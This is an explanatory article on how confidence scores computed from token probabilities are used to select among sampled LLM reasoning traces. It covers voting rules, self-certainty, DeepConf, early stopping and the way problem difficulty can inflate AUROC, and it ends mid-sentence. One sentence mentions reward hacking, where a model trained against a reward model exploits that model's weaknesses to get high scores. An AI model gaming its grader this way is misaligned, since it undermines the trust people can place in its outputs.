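# What token-level confidence scores track when used to pick among reasoning traces

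## Sampling many reasoning traces and choosing one answer

A large language model often gives different answers when asked the same question many times. Confidence-based selection methods choose among these answers by reducing the probabilities the model computed while writing each one to a single score, then favouring answers with high scores. Most of the research concerns problems in mathematics, science and programming, where the model writes out its steps before giving a final answer. The steps and final answer from one attempt are together called a reasoning trace.

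"Confidence" here is a technical term meaning, roughly, that the model put most of the probability on a few possible next tokens at each point in the text. Researchers disagree about how closely confidence correlates with correct answers.

### Why repeated runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, write this distribution over the next token as $p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<i}$ is everything written so far. The software picks a token from the distribution and adds it to the text, and the model then computes a new distribution for the next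 position.

If the software always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), repeated runs give essentially the same trace. Sampling instead draws each token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. Two tokens with logits 2 and 1 have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 at temperature 1, 0.88 and 0.12 at temperature 0.5, and 0.62 and 0.38 at temperature 2. Many set-ups also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p.

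Published experiments use moderate sampling temperatures. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) used 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the DeepConf method, used 0.6 for the Qwen3 models and 1.0 for OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models.

Small differences grow because each later distribution depends on the tokens already written. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled traces reached the correct answer, 25, one by subtracting both distances from 60 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45.

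### Four rules and ten traces

Suppose a model has written ten traces for Henry's question. The answers and scores below are invented, and chosen so that the selection rules disagree. A higher score means more confidence.

| Final answer | Reasoning behind it | Scores of the traces | Votes | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 − 20, ignoring the second stop | 4.7, 4.1, 3.9, 3.6 | 4 | 16.3 |
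| 25 | 60 − 20 − 15, correct | 6.8, 6.3, 6.1 | 3 | 19.2 |
| 45 | 60 − 15, measured from the start | 8.9, 8.2 | 2 | 17.1 |
| 35 | 20 + 15, the wrong stretches of road | 9.4 | 1 | 9.4 |

One sum covers all the rules. Give each trace $t$ a weight $w_t$, add up the weights behind each candidate answer $a$, and return the answer with the largest total:

$$V(a) = \sum_{t:\ \text{answer}(t)=a} w_t$$

Majority voting, which Wang and colleagues named self-consistency, sets every weight to 1. It returns 40, by four votes to three. They expected voting to work because correct reasoning tends to reach the same answer by different routes, while mistakes tend to produce different answers. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same intuition. But when one wrong answer is more likely than the right one, as in the table, sampling more traces makes the vote more likely to return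 that wrong answer. For example, with two possible answers and eleven independent traces, the vote is right about 75% of the time if each trace has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 25% of the time if each has a 40% chance. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) cites earlier work that found this split in systems built from many model calls, where more calls improved results on easy queries and worsened them on hard ones.

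Wrong answers may also vary less in models that reason at length. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) kept the model weights fixed and only switched the reasoning mode on or off, across five benchmarks and 74,944 samples. Two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on in all ten comparisons.

Best-of-N selection gives weight 1 to the highest-scoring trace and 0 to the rest, so here it returns 35, an answer that only one of the ten traces reached. The term covers any scoring method, and much of the literature uses scores from a separately trained model. Below, the score is the model's own confidence unless the text says otherwise.

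Confidence-weighted voting weights each trace's vote by its confidence score. The scores of the three moderately confident traces for 25 add up to 19.2, which is more than the total for the four weak traces for 40 or the two strong ones for 45. Only this one of the four rules gets Henry's question right, though only because the invented scores favour it. If all the scores were equal, the rule would reduce to majority voting, as *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) points out for its own version.

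Confidence filtering discards the lowest-scoring traces before the vote. Keeping the top 30% leaves the traces scored 9.4, 8.9 and 8.2, and 45 wins by two votes to one. The cutoff can change the answer, since keeping the top 60% would include all three traces for 25, which would then win. Fu and colleagues test keeping the top 10% and the top 90%, then weight the remaining votes by confidence. With ten traces, keeping the top 10% is the same as best-of-N selection, but they usually sample 512 traces, which leaves about 51 for the vote.

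The result of weighted voting depends on the scale of the scores. Adding 100 to every score in the table leaves the order of the traces unchanged, but the weighted vote now returns 40 because the weights have become almost equal. Kang and colleagues avoid this problem by voting with ranks. A trace ranked $r$ out of $N$ receives $(N-r+1)^p$ votes, where the user chooses $p$. They call this Borda voting, after an old method for combining ranked preferences. At $p=0$ it is majority voting. As $p$ grows, the most confident traces get more of the weight, and the method approaches best-of-N selection. On Henry's ten traces, changing only $p$ changes the answer, which is 40 at $p=0$, 25 at $p=1$, 45 at $p=2$ and 35 at $p=5$.

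### Why anyone wants a confidence score

The first reason is that voting uses many tokens. Fu and colleagues report that raising the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025, a set of American high-school competition problems, took 511 additional traces per question. They give the additional tokens as 100 million in their introduction, but their results table lists 277 million for the 512-trace vote, or about 18,000 tokens per trace over the 30 problems.

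Most uses of voting take less compute than that. Wang and colleagues suggested that five or ten traces capture most of the gain on the easier benchmarks of 2022, and *Batch-of-Thought* (2026) says that voting usually requires 10 to 40. But in the same paper, voting over only three traces roughly tripled the compute and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

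A good confidence score could save compute by reaching the same accuracy with fewer traces, or by letting the software stop a trace partway through when its confidence drops, as DeepConf does in one of its modes. Simpler rules also save compute by ending sampling once the leading answer seems unlikely to change, and some of them need only a count of votes.

Voting also needs answers that software can match. Fu and colleagues ask the model to put its final answer in a marked box, then extract the contents and compare them as text. This works for a number or a multiple-choice letter, but two working computer programs are rarely identical character for character, so each gets one vote. A confidence score can still rank the programs, but Kang and colleagues observe that majority voting in this case is no better than taking an ordinary sample.

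The usual alternative is a reward model, a second model trained to grade the traces. Kang and colleagues object that reward models are expensive to train and often need as many parameters as the model they grade. They add that a reward model can misgrade material unlike its training data, and that a model optimised against it can learn to exploit its weaknesses for high scores, a problem known as reward hacking.

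Running a grader can also take a lot of compute. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models that write out a check of each solution before giving a verdict. In its main experiment, on 128 competition problems with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a check could be up to twice as long as a solution. By the paper's formula, generating a solution and checking it 32 times takes 65 times as much compute as generating it alone. At equal compute, majority voting did better on small budgets. The grader needed 8 times as much compute to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. The case against reward models in this experiment is therefore about compute rather than quality. In a more recent comparison, *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a step-by-step verifier wrote an average of 44,761 tokens per problem,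 against 5,284 for one trace from the solver.

A confidence score takes very little extra computation by comparison, because the model has already computed the distributions, but the user needs access to them. Fu and colleagues could edit vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, to read the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Providers of closed models do not always expose these probabilities, which *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation of its own method.

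### Ranking well and being calibrated

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct trace scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 means the score ranks traces no better than chance, and 1 means every correct trace scores higher than every incorrect one.

Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match the observed frequency of correct answers. In a well-calibrated model, about 70% of the answers given a 70% chance are correct. Calibration is separate from ranking, because squaring every probability would ruin the calibration but keep the answers in the same order, leaving the AUROC unchanged.

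A confidence score can have a better-than-chance AUROC even when the highest-scoring traces are wrong. Henry's three correct and seven incorrect traces make 21 pairs, and the correct trace scores higher in 12 of them, for an AUROC of 0.57, but the three highest-scoring traces are all wrong. AUROC averages over the whole range of scores, while best-of-N selection and strict filtering depend on the highest ones. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) cites measured per-problem AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.80 across 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Those values are for a different kind of signal, which is how often a trace returns to its own answer after being cut short and continued afresh.

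Selection depends more on ranking the traces well than on calibration. Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the trace's length-adjusted probability. With PaLM-540B, this scored 74.1% on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, against 74.4% for the plain vote. The weights were nearly equal, and they concluded that the model was poorly calibrated and could not distinguish well between right and wrong solutions. Nearly equal weights are not enough to support that conclusion, because they can still be in the right order, in which case best-of-N selection would benefit from them even though a weighted vote would not. Their other experiment, on a version of GPT-3, is better evidence of poor ranking. Taking the trace with the highest log-probability improved accuracy as more traces were sampled, but by much less than voting did.

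### What the score responds to

An AUROC above 0.5 shows that a score correlates with correctness in some collection of traces, but not why. Suppose a score measured only brevity. Easy problems take fewer steps, and models get them right more often, so the score would correlate with correctness over a test set of easy and hard problems. On Henry's question, it would still rank the wrong answer 40, which takes one subtraction, above the right answer 25, which takes two.

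Wang and colleagues' table includes a real case close to this, in which they weighted votes by the raw probability of the whole trace, without adjusting for length. That probability is the product of the token probabilities, none greater than one, so a long trace ends up with a tiny weight whether or not it is right. Accuracy on GSM8K fell to 59.9%, not far above the 56.5% of greedy decoding.

Where a confidence score will fail depends on what makes it rise. A score that rises with short traces will fail on problems with a quick wrong solution, and one that rises with fluent wording will fail on well-written mistakes. Strict filtering lowered accuracy in some settings, which Fu and colleagues attribute to "confidently wrong" traces. The relation between confidence and correctness can even reverse within a single model. Althoubi found that, with the same weights, the log-probability of the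 answer predicted correctness when the reasoning mode was off and error when it was on.

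## How the confidence scores are computed

To compute a confidence score, the software first gives each position in the trace a number based on the model's probabilities there, then combines those numbers into one score for the whole trace. Methods differ at both steps, and the differences can change which trace gets the highest score.

### A number for each position

The most familiar choice is the log-probability of the token the model wrote at position $i$:

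$$\log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

All logarithms here are natural. A token's log-probability is 0 when the model gave the token a probability of 1, and it becomes more negative as the probability falls. Averaging it over the trace gives the mean log-probability. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of minus the mean log-probability. Perplexity falls whenever the mean log-probability rises, so, as Kang and colleagues point out, the trace with the lowest perplexity in best-of-N selection is always the one with the highest mean log-probability.

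The other common scores ignore which token the model wrote. They measure how peaked, or concentrated, the distribution was. Let $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_M$ be the probabilities of all $M$ tokens in the vocabulary at one position, from most to least likely. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \log p_j$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log M$, when all $M$ tokens are equally likely. Low entropy means high confidence, so selection methods use negative entropy as the score.

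Self-certainty, which Kang and colleagues introduced, measures how far the distribution is from a uniform one, where every token has probability $1/M$. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard quantity that is 0 when two distributions are identical:

$$S = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{1}{M} \log \frac{1/M}{p_j} = -\log M - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log p_j$$

Token confidence, the score in DeepConf, averages over only the $k$ most likely tokens and leaves out the constant:

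$$C = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_j$$

Because of the minus sign, the score is high when one token takes nearly all the probability. That token has a log-probability near 0 and adds almost nothing to the score, but the other $k-1$ tokens must then be unlikely, and each adds a large number.

A vocabulary of only four tokens, with $k=4$, is enough to compare the scores.

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Entropy | Token confidence | Self-certainty |
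|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.28 | 1.51 | 0.12 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 3.46 | 2.08 |
| 0.97, 0.03, 0.000001, 0.000001 (rounded) | 0.13 | 7.79 | 6.41 |

In the second row, for example, the four log-probabilities are −0.03, −4.61, −4.61 and −4.61, and the negative of their average is 3.46. The last two columns always differ by $\log 4$, or 1.39, because the top four tokens here are the whole vocabulary. The first distribution has the lowest confidence by all three scores.

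### The written token and the shape of the distribution

With the probabilities in the second row, the model will usually sample the 0.97 token, which has a log-probability of −0.03. Occasionally it will sample one of the 0.01 tokens, which have a log-probability of −4.6. Token confidence is 3.46 in both cases, and entropy and self-certainty don't change either. An unlikely token can affect these scores only by changing the distributions at later positions.

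Fu and colleagues follow the same principle in their code for vLLM. vLLM returns the log-probability of the generated token first, followed by those of the most likely candidates. Their code skips the first entry and averages the rest.

Mean log-probability and entropy are still closely related. If the software samples at temperature 1, the expected log-probability of the next token is $\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, which is minus the entropy. In the second row of the table, the log-probability has a 97% chance of being −0.03 and a 3% chance of being −4.61, for an average of −0.17. Over thousands of tokens, deviations from the expected value mostly cancel out, so the mean log-probability of a long trace should be close to minus its average entropy. At lower temperatures the mean log-probability is higher than this, provided the software records the probabilities before applying the temperature.

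No such relation holds for token confidence or self-certainty, because they weight the tokens differently.

### Why unlikely tokens matter so much

The second and third rows of the table both give the leading token a probability of 0.97 and differ only in how the other three tokens share the remaining 0.03. When the probabilities of two of those three drop from one in a hundred to one in a million, token confidence more than doubles, from 3.46 to 7.79. Samples from the two distributions would look almost the same, since both produce the leading token 97% of the time.

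Entropy multiplies each log-probability by the token's own probability, so a one-in-a-million token adds about 0.00001. Token confidence weights all $k$ tokens equally, so the same token adds 13.8 divided by 4, or about 3.5. Kang and colleagues also tried the sum of the squared probabilities, a score based on Gini impurity, which rises only from 0.9412 to 0.9418 between the two rows.

Self-certainty has the same sensitivity as token confidence. Swapping the two distributions in the KL formula gives $\log M - H$, so entropy also measures a distance from uniform, but with the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction. The direction determines how tokens are weighted, and self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary by $1/M$, however unlikely it is.

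The effect also occurs with large vocabularies. Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the leading token has a probability of 0.97, and the others share the remaining 0.03 equally. Self-certainty is then about 3.5. If one runner-up instead takes 0.029 and the others share the remaining 0.001 equally, self-certainty rises to about 6.9.

In the code that Fu and colleagues published, the early-stopping threshold defaults to 17, which suggests the scale of real scores. A score of 17 means that the geometric mean of the top 20 tokens' probabilities is about one in 24 million. If the top token had a probability of 0.97 and the other 19 split the remaining 0.03 equally, the score would be only 6.1. So when real scores are near 17, most of the score comes from tokens the model had almost no chance of generating.

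A strong model writing a long solution is often nearly certain of the next token. Entropy is then close to 0 whether the alternatives are unlikely or extremely unlikely, but the logarithms of their probabilities still differ, which is an argument for using them. Kang and colleagues chose self-certainty because, in their tests on a set of mathematics problems, it was the only measure they compared that kept improving best-of-N selection as the number of traces rose to 32 and then 64.

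But when two models give the same top token the same probability, the one that gives an alternative one chance in a million isn't obviously more likely to be right than the one that gives it one chance in a hundred. Other reasonable scores give different confidence rankings. For example, scorio, an open-source Python library that implements many of these scores, includes the margin, the gap between the log-probabilities of the two most likely tokens. The margin is 4.57 in the second row of the table and 3.48 in the third, so it ranks them in the opposite order to token confidence.

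Kang and colleagues chose a uniform distribution as the reference point partly on the hypothesis that a confident model should be far from it, since it represents maximum uncertainty. They also tried replacing it with the token frequencies in the model's own answers to training problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. This version gives common tokens most of the weight. In a single run with 64 traces per question, it scored 56.78% on the MATH test problems, against 56.46% for the uniform version. On GSM8K it scored 86.35%, against 88.55%. They kept the uniform version because it transferred better to problems from a different source. The MATH result suggests that the score doesn't need to weight the whole vocabulary equally, although a token that is common overall can still be very unlikely at most positions.

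### Twenty tokens or the whole vocabulary

Fu and colleagues say the mean of their token confidence is "also termed self-certainty" and credit Kang and colleagues for it. The two formulas match when $k$ equals the vocabulary size. Token confidence is then the cross-entropy version of self-certainty, which Kang and colleagues show differs from the KL version only by a constant. The constant affects weighted votes but not rankings.

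With $k=20$ and a vocabulary of many thousands, the scores are different quantities and can rank positions differently. The last two rows of the table show how the ranking can change with $k$. With $k=4$, the third row scores higher than the second, 7.79 to 3.46. With $k=2$, the second row scores higher, 2.32 to 1.77, because the score uses only the top two tokens and leaves out the very unlikely ones that gave the third row its high score.

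Cutting the list at $k$ can also make token confidence rise when the model is less certain. Fu and colleagues say that high token confidence corresponds to a peaked distribution, which is true as long as the top $k$ tokens hold nearly all the probability. If 20 tokens are equally likely and the rest are impossible, token confidence is $\log 20$, or 3.0, the lowest value it can take with $k=20$. If 200 tokens are equally likely, each of the top 20 has a probability of only 0.005, and the score rises to 5.3. Full self-certainty correctly falls in this comparison.

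The top-20 version of self-certainty in scorio avoids this problem by rescaling the 20 probabilities to add up to one, after which both of these distributions score 0. The library's documentation calls the result a biased proxy for the full score that "empirically" preserves its order. When the top 20 tokens hold almost all the probability, the rescaling does little, and the result nearly equals token confidence minus $\log 20$. Language models rarely spread their probability over 200 equally likely tokens, so the reversal is probably uncommon. The choice of $k$ is a more serious concern because the tokens ranked below the first commonly have low probabilities.

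### Averaging over the whole trace

If a trace has $L$ tokens with token confidences $C_1, \dots, C_L$, the simplest score for the trace is their mean:

$$C_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} C_i$$

Kang and colleagues average self-certainty in the same way. By contrast, reward models that grade a solution step by step usually take the lowest grade as the grade of the whole solution, on the view that one bad step is enough to spoil it. Kang and colleagues defend averaging by arguing that an early mistake also lowers the model's confidence in later steps, which brings down the average.

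Their evidence for this is one worked example with two traces for the same quadratic equation. One trace has a mistake in its first step, but the calculations after it are correct. Self-certainty was lower for those later steps than for the matching steps in the correct trace, while negative perplexity was about the same for both. They acknowledge that averaging may not be the best choice, and one pair of traces can't settle whether it is.

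The differences in score can be small, as in another example from the paper. A shop charges $5 for a glass, but every second glass costs 60% of the price, and the question is how much 16 glasses cost. The trace that correctly answered $64 had a self-certainty of 17.81. A second trace cut the price by 40% again for each further glass and answered $12.50, with a self-certainty of 17.13. Best-of-N selection would choose the correct trace, but in a vote weighted by self-certainty, that trace would count for only 4% more than the wrong one.

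Scores based on the written tokens also need a rule for combining positions, usually the mean or the sum. The sum penalises long traces. PiCSAR, a method that scorio also implements, adds the log-probability of the reasoning to that of the final answer. One version divides the reasoning part by its length but leaves the answer part as a sum. Three answer tokens with log-probabilities of −0.1 each then count as much as 10,000 reasoning tokens averaging −0.3.

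### Scoring part of a trace

Fu and colleagues object that an average over the whole trace can hide a local breakdown. This is true when traces are long. Suppose a trace has 18,000 tokens, about the average for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, and token confidence is 17 everywhere except in one stretch of 2,048 tokens, where it drops to 12. The mean over the whole trace is still 16.4.

Their alternative starts with group confidence, the average over a sliding window of $W$ tokens, usually 2,048. For the window ending at position $i$,

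$$G_i = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{j=i-W+1}^{i} C_j$$

Group confidence averages over a window of tokens because the confidence of a single token is noisy. One token with a confidence of 3 among tokens at 17 lowers the average of a 2,048-token window by only 0.007, so group confidence drops noticeably only when many tokens in the window have low confidence. In tests, windows of 512 and 1,024 tokens gave slightly less accurate selections on average.

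They then turn the group confidences into a score for the trace. The lowest group confidence is the smallest one:

$$C_{\text{lowest}} = \min_i G_i$$

In the 18,000-token example this gives 12, so the weak stretch determines the whole score. Fu and colleagues argue that a very weak stretch in the middle of a trace can decide whether the answer is right. They describe confidence dropping sharply when words such as "wait" and "however" pile up, which they say disrupts the reasoning and leads to later errors. That is an interpretation, and the score cannot distinguish a model making a mistake from one correcting a mistake it has just noticed.

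Bottom-10% group confidence is less extreme. If $B$ is the set of windows with the lowest tenth of group confidences,

$$C_{\text{bottom}} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} G_i$$

Fu and colleagues report that using the lowest-confidence 10% of windows worked well for finding the problematic parts of traces across their models and datasets. Averaging over many windows makes the score depend less on any one of them, but the windows overlap heavily. An 18,000-token trace has 15,953 full windows of 2,048 tokens, and each window shares 2,047 tokens with the next. The lowest 10%, about 1,600 windows, could all come from the same low-confidence stretch.

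Tail confidence ignores everything before the last $K$ tokens, where $K$ is again usually 2,048:

$$C_{\text{tail}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=L-K+1}^{L} C_i$$

Their reason is that long traces often get worse towards the end, and that the last steps matter most for the answer. A trace can start well and still reach a wrong conclusion. They also tried scoring only the first 10% of each trace, but those scores predicted correctness poorly. They think this is because the opening is mostly setup, paraphrase and early planning.

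In histograms of traces from 30 competition problems, with 4,096 traces per problem, bottom-10% and tail confidence separated correct from incorrect traces better than mean confidence did.

The three scores below come from invented traces of ten tokens each, with a window and a tail of three tokens.

| Trace | Token confidence at each position | Mean | Lowest group | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14, 14, 14, 14, 14, 14, 14, 14, 14, 14 | **14.0** | **14.0** | **14.0** |
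| B | 18, 18, 18, 9, 9, 9, 18, 18, 17, 16 | **15.0** | **9.0** | **17.0** |
| C | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 18, 18, 18 | **13.8** | **12.0** | **18.0** |

Best-of-N selection would choose trace B using mean confidence, trace A using lowest-group confidence, and trace C using tail confidence. Trace B ranks first by mean confidence but last by lowest-group confidence because its confidence is very high except at three tokens in the middle. Bottom-10% group confidence gives the same result as lowest-group confidence here because each trace has only eight windows, so the lowest tenth is just one window.

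If the three traces had different final answers, the choice of score would decide which answer the user saw. The numbers alone aren't enough to choose between the scores, because the better choice depends on whether the low-confidence stretch in B was a real error, and whether C's high-confidence ending came from sound reasoning or from the model restating a conclusion it had already reached.

### Traces shorter than the window

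With a ten-token window, each invented trace would have only one group, so its lowest group confidence would equal its mean confidence. Trace B would then move from last place to first.

The same thing happens with real traces that are shorter than the window. The scorio library shrinks the window to the length of the trace, which leaves one group, and it shortens the tail in the same way. For a trace of 300 tokens, with the usual window and tail of 2,048 tokens, the mean, the bottom-10%, the lowest group and the tail are therefore all the same number, so an experiment on answers this short cannot show whether local scores work better.

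The problem is milder for traces slightly longer than the window. In a trace of 2,500 tokens, the last 2,048 make up 82% of the text, so tail confidence is still mostly an average over the whole trace. In a trace of 18,000 tokens, they make up 11%. Fu and colleagues also tested using the last 10% of the trace as the tail, which keeps the proportion fixed.

Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) instead shortened the window to 64 tokens in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, where they compared DeepConf with their own method on problems that need much less reasoning than competition mathematics. The shorter window keeps the score local but makes it more sensitive to individual tokens. The single weak token that lowered the score of a 2,048-token window by 0.007 lowers the score of a 64-token window by 0.22. Results with the short window are therefore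 weak evidence about how DeepConf behaves with its original one.

Software that checks the score while the model is still writing needs a rule for what to do before the first window is full. If it waits, it can never stop a trace shorter than the window. It could instead average the tokens so far, but then a few uncertain words at the start could end the trace. The example code in Hugging Face's *Add pipeline tag and official links*, a change to the documentation of a community version of DeepConf, sets a 2,048-token window but limits the model to 512 new tokens. No window ever fills, so a program that waited for a full one would never stop a trace early.

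A longer trace has more windows and so more chances of a low minimum, which is one way trace length can affect the score.

### Stopping weak traces early

Fu and colleagues use the lowest group confidence to stop traces that they expect to discard anyway. For each new problem, the model first writes 16 complete warm-up traces. The software sets a threshold, $s$, from the lowest group confidence of each. While the model writes further traces, the software tracks the average confidence of the latest 2,048 tokens and stops the trace if the average falls below $s$.

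The rule works because the lowest group confidence can never rise as the trace gets longer. Once any window's confidence falls below $s$, the finished trace's lowest group confidence would also be below $s$, so a filter with the same threshold would have discarded the trace. Mean confidence doesn't have this property, because it can rise after a weak start, and tail confidence is unknown until the trace ends.

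The two versions, DeepConf-low and DeepConf-high, aim to keep the top 10% and the top 90% of traces. The top 10% of 16 warm-up traces is 1.6 traces, so the exact threshold $s$ depends on how it is defined, and the paper gives two definitions. The first is the 90th percentile of the warm-up scores, which with the usual interpolation is halfway between the second- and third-highest scores. The second is the lowest score among the top 10%, which is either the highest or second-highest score, depending on how the software rounds 1.6.

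Suppose the three highest warm-up scores are 15.2, 14.8 and 14.4. The threshold could be 14.6, 14.8 or 15.2, and DeepConf-low would finish a new trace whose weakest window scored 14.7 only if the threshold were 14.6. If new traces resemble the warm-up traces, each has a 1 in 17 (6%) chance of scoring above the highest of the 16 warm-up scores and a 3 in 17 (18%) chance of scoring above the third-highest. DeepConf-low should therefore stop between 82% and 94% of the traces it starts after the warm-up.

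A threshold set from 16 traces will be noisy. Fu and colleagues compared warm-up sets of 8, 16 and 32 traces with a filter applied to all 512 finished traces, and accuracy usually differed by no more than one percentage point. A larger warm-up set gives a steadier threshold but takes more compute, since every warm-up trace runs to the end.

DeepConf also decides when to stop sampling altogether. After the warm-up and after each new trace, it adds up the confidence-weighted votes and calculates the leading answer's share of the total. It stops when that share reaches 95% or the number of traces reaches a fixed limit, which ranged from 32 to 512 in the experiments. In the earlier table for Henry's bike trip, the leading answer had 19.2 of the 62.0 total, or 31%, so DeepConf would keep sampling.

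The token savings that Fu and colleagues emphasize come from both stopping weak traces and ending sampling early. In their results for Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, with a limit of 512 traces, majority voting used 200 million tokens over the 30 problems. DeepConf-low used 140 million when it only stopped weak traces and 66 million when it could also end sampling early, so the second rule saved more than the first. Across three models and five benchmarks, stopping weak traces alone saved between 23% and 57% of the tokens.

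The 30% saving for Qwen3-32B is modest for a rule that should stop more than 80% of new traces. It implies that the stopped traces had written roughly two-thirds of their tokens, on average, before a window fell below the threshold. The savings also shrink when the limit on the number of traces is smaller, because the software never stops warm-up traces, which make up half of the total at a limit of 32.

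## Problem difficulty and the quality of a trace

Every selection rule described so far compares traces of the same problem, but researchers often test confidence scores on traces from many problems at once. To help choose an answer, a score must be higher for correct traces than for incorrect traces of the same problem. A score can also do well on these tests just because it is higher on easy problems than on hard ones.

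### A perfect AUROC with no selection value

Suppose a model writes ten traces for each of two problems. On the easy problem, all ten are correct and score about 12. On the hard one, all ten are wrong and score about 9. Every correct trace scores higher than every incorrect one, so the AUROC over all twenty traces (the pooled AUROC) is 1. But picking a trace by score, or by any other rule, can't change the result on either problem, because each problem's traces are all correct or all wrong. The within-problem AUROC is undefined for both problems because it needs at least one correct and one incorrect trace.

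*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a less extreme example. A model answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and each answer is scored 0.95 if its question is easy and 0.05 if it is hard. The scores are perfectly calibrated, and their pooled AUROC is 0.95 when there are equal numbers of answers to easy and hard questions. But all answers to the same question get the same score, so confidence-weighted voting gives the same result as majority voting, and best-of-N selection picks a trace at random.

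Such a score could still show a user which final answers to double-check, or which problems need more traces.

### Most pairs come from different problems

An AUROC is a share of pairs, so the pooled AUROC is a weighted average of two others:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda A_{\text{same}} + (1-\lambda) A_{\text{diff}}$$

$A_{\text{same}}$ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs from the same problem in which the correct trace scores higher, with ties counting half. $A_{\text{diff}}$ is the same share for pairs from different problems, and $\lambda$ is the proportion of all such pairs that come from the same problem.

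In most experiments $\lambda$ is small. With 30 problems and the same number of traces for each, it is at most 1/30, and it is lower when some problems are easier than others. Sampling more traces per problem doesn't raise this limit. When $\lambda$ is 1/30, improving $A_{\text{same}}$ from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the pooled AUROC by only 0.013.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) measured AUROC separately for pairs of answers to different questions and pairs of answers to the same question. AUROC was higher for different-question pairs in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and score, although the 95% interval for the difference lay above zero in only 47. For one score, the logit gap, the overall AUROC was 0.801 for different-question pairs and 0.583 for same-question pairs. The pooled AUROC was 0.799 because different-question pairs made up 99.05% of the total on average. A reader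 who saw only the pooled figure would badly overestimate how well the score chooses between two answers to the same question.

Some experiments use only one trace per problem, so $\lambda$ is 0. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that difficulty alone could produce any AUROC these experiments report. A score that depends only on the question has a within-problem AUROC of exactly 0.5, so 0.5 is the right baseline for that measure.

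The same paper describes a flaw in estimating a problem's difficulty from the model's other traces. If 3 of 10 traces are correct, a correct trace has 2 correct traces among the other 9, while an incorrect trace has 3. Every incorrect trace therefore gets a higher estimated success rate than every correct one. This arithmetic makes the estimate's within-problem AUROC 0, so any confidence score would look good by comparison.

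Unfinished traces can also inflate the results. When a trace reaches the token limit without giving an answer, graders usually count it as wrong. A score may separate these traces from correct ones very well, but this doesn't help with voting because unfinished traces have no answer to vote for. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) computes the within-problem AUROC only on traces that reached an answer.

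### What the DeepConf histograms can show

Fu and colleagues found that tail and bottom-10% confidence separated correct from incorrect traces better than mean confidence did. Their histograms cover HMMT25, a set of 30 problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, with 4,096 traces per problem. They don't mention splitting the traces by problem or adjusting for difficulty, so the histograms appear to pool all 122,880 traces. If so, at most one in 30 pairs of a correct and an incorrect trace comes from the same problem, and the gap between the two distributions could be mostly due to some problems being harder than others.

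The filtering experiments in the same paper are better evidence, because the filter ranks each problem's traces separately. On HMMT25, four of the five models were more accurate when the filter kept the top 10% of traces by tail or bottom-10% confidence than when it kept the top 10% by mean confidence, which agrees with the histograms. The exception was DeepSeek-8B, whose accuracy was 84.3% with mean confidence, 83.9% with tail confidence and 79.5% with bottom-10% confidence.

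*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* raises a similar problem. It trained a small neural network to predict correctness from the sequence of token confidences, then measured AUROC on traces from 300 unseen questions, with 128 traces per question. It gives no within-question figure, and at most one in 300 of the pairs of correct and incorrect traces that AUROC compares can come from the same question. Keeping the test questions out of training prevents the network from memorising them, but the network can still learn what confidence usually looks like on a hard question. Weighting votes by the network's score beat majority voting by less than one percentage point on all three benchmarks. The paper attributes the small gain to voting being a coarse measure of trace quality, but a score that mostly tracked difficulty would give the same result.

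### Within-question discrimination and calibration

Taubenfeld and colleagues proposed a measure that leaves out comparisons between questions. For each question $q$, let $R_q^+$ be the correct traces and $R_q^-$ the incorrect ones, and let $c$ be the confidence score. Within-question discrimination is

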